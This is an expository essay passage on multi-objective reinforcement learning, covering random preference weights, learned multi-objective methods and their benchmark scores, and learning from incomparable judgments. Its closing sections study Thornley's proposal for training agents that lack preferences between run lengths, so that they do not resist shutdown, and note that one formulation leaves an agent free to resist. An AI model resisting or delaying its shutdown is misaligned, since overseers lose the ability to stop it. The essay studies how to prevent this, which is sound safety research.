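Within a single problem, an agent that picks new weights at every step can undo its own plan. In the earlier trading example, the agent starts with A, now worth (3, 0). It may swap A for B, worth (0, 3), and may then swap B for A−, worth (2, 0). Suppose that before each choice the agent draws the weight on the first objective uniformly at random from 0 to 1. It swaps A for B if the first draw is below 1/2, and then swaps B for A− if the second draw is above 3/5. One time in five, it therefore ends up with A−, which is worse than the A it started with. If it keeps its first draw, this never happens, because any weight that favours B over A also favours B over A−.

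So the agent needs to remember only one weight for each objective, however long the horizon. An agent that pursues an unsupported policy has to store the policy itself or a target for each possible next state instead.

An agent that draws its weights at random and then keeps them can still do worse than it had to, because a lottery between undominated policies may itself be dominated. In the coin-flip example with X and Y, a weight below 1/11 or above 10/11 leads to one of the lopsided policies. If every weight is equally likely, the agent averages about (4.59, 4.59) over all the draws, when it could have had (5, 5).

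People sometimes behave similarly. In what psychologists call *coherent arbitrariness*, a person's first valuation of an unfamiliar good is arbitrary, but later valuations are consistent with it. *Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, analyses how a rational person with incomplete preferences would choose, to help explain coherent arbitrariness and why people tend to stick with the status quo. An agent that can't rank its options has good reason to let an arbitrary early choice guide later ones, though these habits are usually treated as anomalies.

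### Do random weights reach every undominated policy?

An agent that draws new weights for each problem passes the two-menu test. If all weights are equally likely, it picks A+ from the first menu 52.5% of the time and B otherwise, and it picks A+ and B+ equally often from the second. It never picks A from the first menu or B from the second.

It doesn't pass every such test, though. When it chooses between (2.5, 1) and (3, 0.5), it picks each half the time. When it chooses between (2.5, 1) and (2, 2), it picks (2.5, 1) if the weight on the first objective is above 2/3. But when all three are available it never picks (2.5, 1), although neither of the others is better on both objectives. So by Ok and Tserenjigmid's criterion, a lack of strict preference doesn't explain its choices. They show more generally that maximising a randomly drawn utility function meets their criterion in some cases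 but not others.

An agent that chooses its weights at random can also miss supported policies. In the reservoir, turbines-then-canal is best only when the weights are exactly equal, which has probability zero, so the agent always follows A or B. In the worked backup, it gets (3, 0.5) and (0.5, 3) 40% of the time each and (2, 2) the other 20%. In the chain where rewards double at each step, it follows only the two policies at the ends.

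An agent could instead draw the weights in the Chebyshev method at random, which gives every undominated value vector of a deterministic policy some chance of being chosen. But finding the best deterministic policy for those weights is NP-hard, so the agent would lose the advantage of efficient planning. A designer who only wants the agent to show some preferential gaps doesn't need to give all of these vectors a chance.

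### When the model changes

Weights are also more useful than a stored policy when the agent's model of the world turns out to be wrong. Suppose the reservoir operator has weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and plans to use the turbines twice. After the first release, rain refills the reservoir, but the operator finds that silt has cut the yield of a turbine release from (2.4, 0.8) to (0.7, 0.7). A canal release still yields (0.8, 2.4), which is now better on both objectives. The rest of the old policy is therefore dominated, and an operator who replans with the same weights will switch to the canal, which has a weighted score of 1.44, compared with 0.7 for the turbines.

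If the operator had known that silt might build up, the original plan could have included this switch. The planner would have treated the discovery as a chance event and added what the operator knows about the turbines to the state. Replanning after the discovery with the same weights gives the same result as planning for it in advance, apart from ties.

Changing the weights after a surprise is riskier because it can undo earlier choices, as drawing new weights at every step can. But keeping the old weights can't prevent every regret. An agent may take the route that looked better and later discover that the other one led to a better outcome on every objective. An agent with complete preferences can make the same mistake.

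New objectives are harder to handle because the old weights don't cover them. If the operator learns that releases also affect a fishery downstream, they have to choose a weight for fish. The ratio between the weights for electricity and irrigation can stay the same, so earlier choices about those two goods still fit the new plan. But until the operator chooses a weight for fish, their preferences don't rank a policy with more fish against one with more electricity, even if every earlier choice was consistent with complete preferences.

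The agent also needs a rule for when to drop its weights. If it never drops them, it will behave like an agent with complete preferences in every problem except those with new objectives. If it drops them while earlier rewards still count towards the same totals, it may end up with less of every objective than it could have had. It can safely choose new weights when it starts a problem whose rewards don't count towards the earlier totals, so its designers have to specify where one problem ends and the next begins.

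## Learned agents in larger environments

In current benchmarks, a state can consist of up to 348 numbers, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. A planner cannot list all such states, so it cannot use value iteration or White's recursion. Researchers instead use reinforcement learning to train a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each action.

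Weighting the objectives and training an ordinary single-objective agent still works in principle. But only the best policy for those weights is guaranteed to be undominated, and training rarely finds exactly that policy, so a learned policy may be dominated. Most research on deep multi-objective reinforcement learning also has the larger goal of covering the whole undominated set.

### One network for every trade-off

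Many programs train one network that takes the weights as an extra input. Before each practice run, the program draws weights at random. It records the rewards for each objective separately, then makes an action more likely if its weighted results were better than expected. After training, a user can enter any weights, and the network should follow a policy that suits those weights.

Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this training wastes information. If an action turns out 1 unit better than expected on speed and 1 unit worse on energy, equal weights cancel the two signals. On robot-control benchmarks, they found that the objectives pulled the network in opposite directions in 36% to 53% of training steps. Their program, D³PO, builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how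 far each update can change the policy. D³PO limits each objective separately and applies the weights afterwards. It also penalises the network if its behaviour changes too little when the weights change.

The cancellation may not be a fault, since an agent with equal weights should be neutral about such an action. The paper's analysis also shows that the order of the two steps makes no difference until an update reaches PPO's limit. Still, both changes helped in tests. On a humanoid robot with two objectives, the full program reached a hypervolume (the area its policies dominate) of 376,000. It reached only 150,000 without the separate limits and 232,000 without the penalty, and in both cases the network ended up with a single trade-off regardless of the weights.

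A network can also take a target as its input. In *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022), an early example, the user enters the total reward wanted on each objective and the number of steps in which to collect it. The program learns from its own practice runs. If it took some action and then collected (4, 3) over the next six steps, it stores that action as the right answer for that state with a target of (4, 3) and six steps left, and the network learns to predict these answers. To find better policies, the program takes an undominated total from its records, raises one entry slightly, and runs with the result as its new target. As in Pareto Q-learning, it subtracts each reward it receives from the target.

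Unlike weights, targets can select unsupported policies. In the deterministic version of Deep Sea Treasure, the network found all ten undominated value vectors, while a rival program that trained a separate policy for each set of weights found only the two extremes. Reymond and colleagues also tested the network on artificial grids with up to nine objectives.

However, the stored answers come from single runs, so the network can learn the wrong action when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 5, and another gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every record of a total of 10 comes from the gamble, so a network given a target of 10 learns to gamble and averages 1. In the coin-flip example with X and Y, the balanced policy averages (5, 5), but no single run yields (5, 5), so the records contain no examples of that target.

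### A population of policies

Other programs train a separate network for each of many trade-offs. *C-MORL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a few ordinary single-objective agents, such as six with weights running from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.2. It then picks the policies with the widest gaps around them and trains copies of each to improve one objective while keeping every other objective above a set fraction of its previous level. A fraction of 90% worked best in one test. The result is a list of networks with their measured value vectors. A user who enters weights gets the listed policy with the highest weighted sum.

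The table compares hypervolumes for this program and D³PO. The units differ from row to row.

| Problem | Objectives | C-MORL, as Liu and colleagues report it | C-MORL, as Ambadkar and colleagues report it | D³PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 2 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| Hopper | 3 | 2.29 | 1.62 | 2.20 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 2 | 3.13 | 0.59 | 2.88 |
| Ant | 3 | 4.09 | 0.99 | 3.65 |
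| Humanoid | 2 | 3.43 | 2.08 | 4.03 |
| Heating a building | 9 | 7.93 | 6.38 | 7.77 |

D³PO beats the later C-MORL figures in every row but the original ones in only one. Ambadkar and colleagues say they gave every program the same number of practice steps, 5 million on these problems. They attribute the discrepancy partly to newer versions of the simulated robots. They also say that the original budgets of 1.5 to 2.5 million steps left out parallel processes, and that the true numbers were therefore six to eight times higher.

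Their other comparisons need checking because, for Humanoid and both versions of Hopper, their figures for a method called PreCo are identical to those Liu and colleagues gave for a different method, GPI-LS. This suggests a copying error or the reuse of old results, so the table is weak evidence that D³PO beats those methods under equal conditions.

A larger population of policies leaves less training for each one. On Hopper with two objectives and 1.5 million steps, starting with six policies gave a hypervolume of 1.39, while starting with eleven gave 1.32. Doubling the steps for six policies raised the hypervolume to 1.45.

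Liu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of policies and training rounds, their program's running time grows only linearly with the number of objectives. However, a fixed number of policies covers the undominated set more thinly as objectives are added. On the nine-objective heating problem, three rival programs had not finished after 100 hours.

*Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2026) describes a newer program that builds the population from existing agents, starting with one specialist per objective. The program finds a wide gap between known policies and chooses weights that point towards its middle. It then mixes the specialists' recorded experience in those proportions and trains a new network to imitate the recorded actions, giving more influence to actions that the specialists rate highly. On five simulated robot tasks,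 its results were comparable to those of established methods.

According to the paper's abstract, the method needs 0.001% of the practice steps that other methods need. According to its introduction, the other methods used up to 1,000 times as many steps, which would make the figure 0.1%. Neither figure includes training the specialists, so the total training required is roughly one single-objective run per objective.

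### Training time

*MO-Playground* (Janwani, Novoseller et al., 2026) reports that multi-objective training has typically taken about ten times as long as the best single-objective training. A single-objective program can teach a four-legged robot to walk in minutes, whereas one earlier multi-objective program took five days on a single graphics card to cover seven objectives. Much of the gap comes from software that runs only a few simulations at once.

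Their own program runs thousands in parallel. It uses a *hypernetwork*, a network that takes the weights as input and outputs all the parameters of a second network, which controls the robot. The program was 26 to 271 times faster than programs for ordinary processors and up to 19 times faster than an earlier program for graphics cards. It covered six objectives for a simulated humanoid in about two hours.

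Janwani and colleagues recommend always including the most extreme weights in training, so that the results include policies such as standing still to save energy. Such a policy may be undominated, but hardly anyone would want it. Extreme weights can also produce dominated policies, because they ignore some objectives.

Running time also depends on the choice of method. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) timed ten multi-objective programs for 100,000 steps each on the same computer. The fastest took about nine minutes and the slowest took 3.6 hours.

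### What the scores hide

As *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, finding the true undominated set is usually intractable. Researchers therefore compare programs with each other, mostly by hypervolume. The highest-scoring program may still have found only dominated policies, if no program has discovered the better ones.

de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, compared a network that takes weights as input with plain PPO, which has one reward and ignores the weights. They used three games with three objectives each. They also measured *expected utility*, the average over many weights of the best weighted sum that any of the program's policies achieves.

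| Game | Hypervolume, plain PPO | Hypervolume, with weights | Expected utility, plain PPO | Expected utility, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle arena | 1.330 | 0.365 | 2.31 | 1.69 |
| Snake | 1.168 | 1.021 | 1.99 | 1.97 |
| Tetris | 0.127 | 0.428 | 5.68 | 5.82 |

Plain PPO did better on both measures in two of the three games, by an especially large margin in the battle arena. The researchers scaled each objective from 0 to 1 and placed the reference point 0.1 below the worst values, so the largest possible hypervolume is about $1.1^3=1.331$. Plain PPO's hypervolume of 1.330 means it came close to the best recorded result on all three objectives at once, so it dominated nearly everything the network with weights had learned. An agent that needs only one good policy would have done better in this game without multi-objective training.

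Neither measure shows whether the network acts according to its weights. Expected utility assumes that the user always gets the best policy in the set, but the network may carry out a different one. The researchers therefore also measured the correlation between each objective's weight and the result on that objective, on a scale from −1 to 1. In Tetris, the three correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87. In Snake, the correlation was 0.96 for the death objective but −0.66 for the corpse objective, so the network tended to do worse on the corpse objective when that objective had more weight.

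With exact planning, raising one weight while holding the others fixed never lowers that objective's total. The negative correlation therefore suggests that the network had not found the best policies for its weights, though the researchers also suspect poor reward design.

They also changed the weights halfway through a 1,000-step Tetris run, from favoring combinations and fast drops to favoring only rotation. The network soon began rotating pieces much more often. This flexibility is useful if the user's goals change.

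### Learning from pairs that people can't rank

All these programs need someone to specify the rewards. When nobody can, a program may learn them from people who compare two recorded runs, or *trajectories*, and say which is better. Programmers often discard the pairs that a judge can't rank. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, keep these pairs as evidence of conflicting objectives. Their judges can say that either trajectory is better, that the two are equal, or that they are incomparable.

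The model assumes that each trajectory has a hidden value vector with a known number of entries, $d$. If $\delta$ is the first vector minus the second, the four answers have the scores

$$h_{\text{first}}=\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i,\qquad h_{\text{second}}=-\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i,$$

$$h_{\text{equal}}=\alpha,\qquad h_{\text{incomparable}}=\gamma\sqrt d\,\operatorname{std}(\delta)+\beta.$$

The probability of an answer is proportional to $e^h$. The standard deviation is large when the trajectories differ much more on some objectives than on others, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the judge responds to that unevenness. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how readily the judge gives the last two answers in general.

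With two objectives and $\gamma=\sqrt2/4\approx0.354$, the standard-deviation term is simply $|\delta_1-\delta_2|/4$. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0$ gives these probabilities:

| Trajectories | First is better | Second is better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (3, 1) | 21.5% | 21.5% | 35.5% | 21.5% |
| (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 15.7% | 15.7% | 25.9% | 42.7% |
| (10, 0) and (0, 1) | 83.9% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 14.6% |

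This judge ranks (10, 0) above (0, 1), a pair that plain Pareto dominance leaves unranked. It gives "first is better" a higher probability than "incomparable" exactly when the first trajectory has the higher weighted sum for every weight from 1/4 to 3/4, the same range used in the reply to the cake objection. A larger $\gamma$ widens the range. When $\gamma$ is about 0.707, the range runs from 0 to 1 and the criterion becomes plain Pareto dominance.

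A program fits the model by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the judge's answers. With one objective and the usual model, the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in $\delta$. Drago and colleagues prove that the loss cannot be convex with two or more objectives if the model meets some modest requirements. The most likely answer must be "equal" when the value vectors are identical, a preference when one trajectory is vastly better on every objective, and "incomparable" when each trajectory is vastly better on some objective.

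The "incomparable" answer shows why. At $\delta=(8,-8)$ and $(-8,8)$, the judge above gives this answer 93.7% of the time, so the loss is 0.07. Halfway between them, at $(0,0)$, the probability is 21.5% and the loss is 1.54. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so the loss isn't convex. It is higher in the middle because the answer shows that the objectives conflict but not which trajectory is better on each.

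A program that adjusts its estimates step by step can therefore get stuck at a fit that is better than similar fits but not the best overall. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error. Part of their bound depends on how often judges answer "incomparable" and doesn't shrink with more data. They can find the best fit for two objectives by solving a finite number of convex problems, but they leave an efficient method for three as an open question.

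Even perfect data don't fully determine the rewards. Halving the difference between two objectives and doubling $\gamma$ leaves every probability unchanged. But a planner doesn't necessarily need the original rewards. If the program fixes $\gamma$ at 0.707, it learns the judge's objectives as the mixtures $\tfrac14r_1+\tfrac34r_2$ and $\tfrac34r_1+\tfrac14r_2$, and their plain Pareto order matches the judge's ranking. With three or more objectives the problem is worse, because infinitely many lists of rewards fit the same answers. These lists all have the same equally weighted sum, though, so a planner can still use that sum to find one undominated policy.

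### Training an agent to choose at random

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferential gaps. The agent should have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, where length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Thornley counts random choice as a lack of preference, so the agent must learn to choose trajectory lengths at random. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because every Markov decision process has an optimal policy that never randomises. Thornley therefore proposes reducing the reward for repeating a length and keeping the agent from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before.

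To see how this works, imagine an agent that collects coins on a grid and can press a button to delay shutdown. It practises in pairs of runs. Its reward for a run is the fraction it collects of the coins available at that length, halved if the previous run had the same length. If it always collects every coin and presses the button with probability $p$, its expected reward for the pair is

$$2-\tfrac12\big(p^2+(1-p)^2\big).$$

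This is 1.5 if the agent always chooses the same length and reaches its maximum of 1.75 at $p=1/2$. Alternating lengths would earn 2, but the agent can't remember what it did last time. Leaving coins behind lowers the reward at either length, so the agent also learns to collect them efficiently. If the reward were the number of coins collected rather than the fraction, with one available in a short run and three in a long one, the agent would do best by always pressing the button.

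Thornley reports that a 2025 test with coauthors on simple reinforcement-learning agents worked well. This supports the claim that training can produce such behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the behaviour would last in a much more capable system. The training method has no preferential gaps, since it maximises a single number over a series of runs. The gaps appear only when one looks at the agent's choices run by run.

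POST fits the Pareto model if the objectives include the probability of each run length and the negative of that probability, as well as separate counts of coins from short and long runs. A policy can then dominate another only if both give every length the same probability. With the coin counts alone, a short run with no coins would be worth (0, 0), and any long run with coins would dominate it. But adding the probabilities leaves the agent free to resist shutdown, since resisting changes them and so leaves resisting and not resisting unranked.

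Thornley therefore adds further conditions and derives a rule called *Neutrality+*, under which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the lengths. As in the paperclip example, one can model this by putting fixed weights on the average utility for each length. A rule of this form violates the independence axiom. Suppose long runs are always worth 0. Gamble S has a 90% chance of a short run worth 1, and gamble T has a 10% chance of a short run worth 2. The agent prefers T because its short runs are better. If we mix each gamble equally with a third that has a 50% chance of a short run worth 0, the average short run is worth 0.45/0.7 = 0.64 in the mixture with S and 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 in the mixture with T, so the preference reverses. The multi-utility theorem therefore doesn't apply to this agent.

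The rule can nevertheless make planning cheap. Thornley says that such an agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect the chance of shutdown at any moment. A planner can apply this directly by fixing a shutdown probability $q_t$ for each step and computing

$$v_t(s)=\max_a\Big\{R(s,a)+(1-q_t)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,\text{no shutdown})\,v_{t+1}(s')\Big\},$$

where $v_t(s)$ is the best expected total from step $t$ onwards. This is ordinary value iteration with a discount factor that depends on the step. It keeps one number per state and takes about as much computation as planning for an agent with complete preferences. Delaying shutdown has no value in itself, because pressing the button doesn't change $q_t$.

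This shortcut agrees with the separate averages if, at each step, the real probability of shutdown is the same in every state the policy might have reached. If some runs happen to reach states where shutdown is less likely, those runs are overrepresented among the long ones. The average for each length is then a ratio of two quantities that both depend on the policy, and this recursion no longer computes it.
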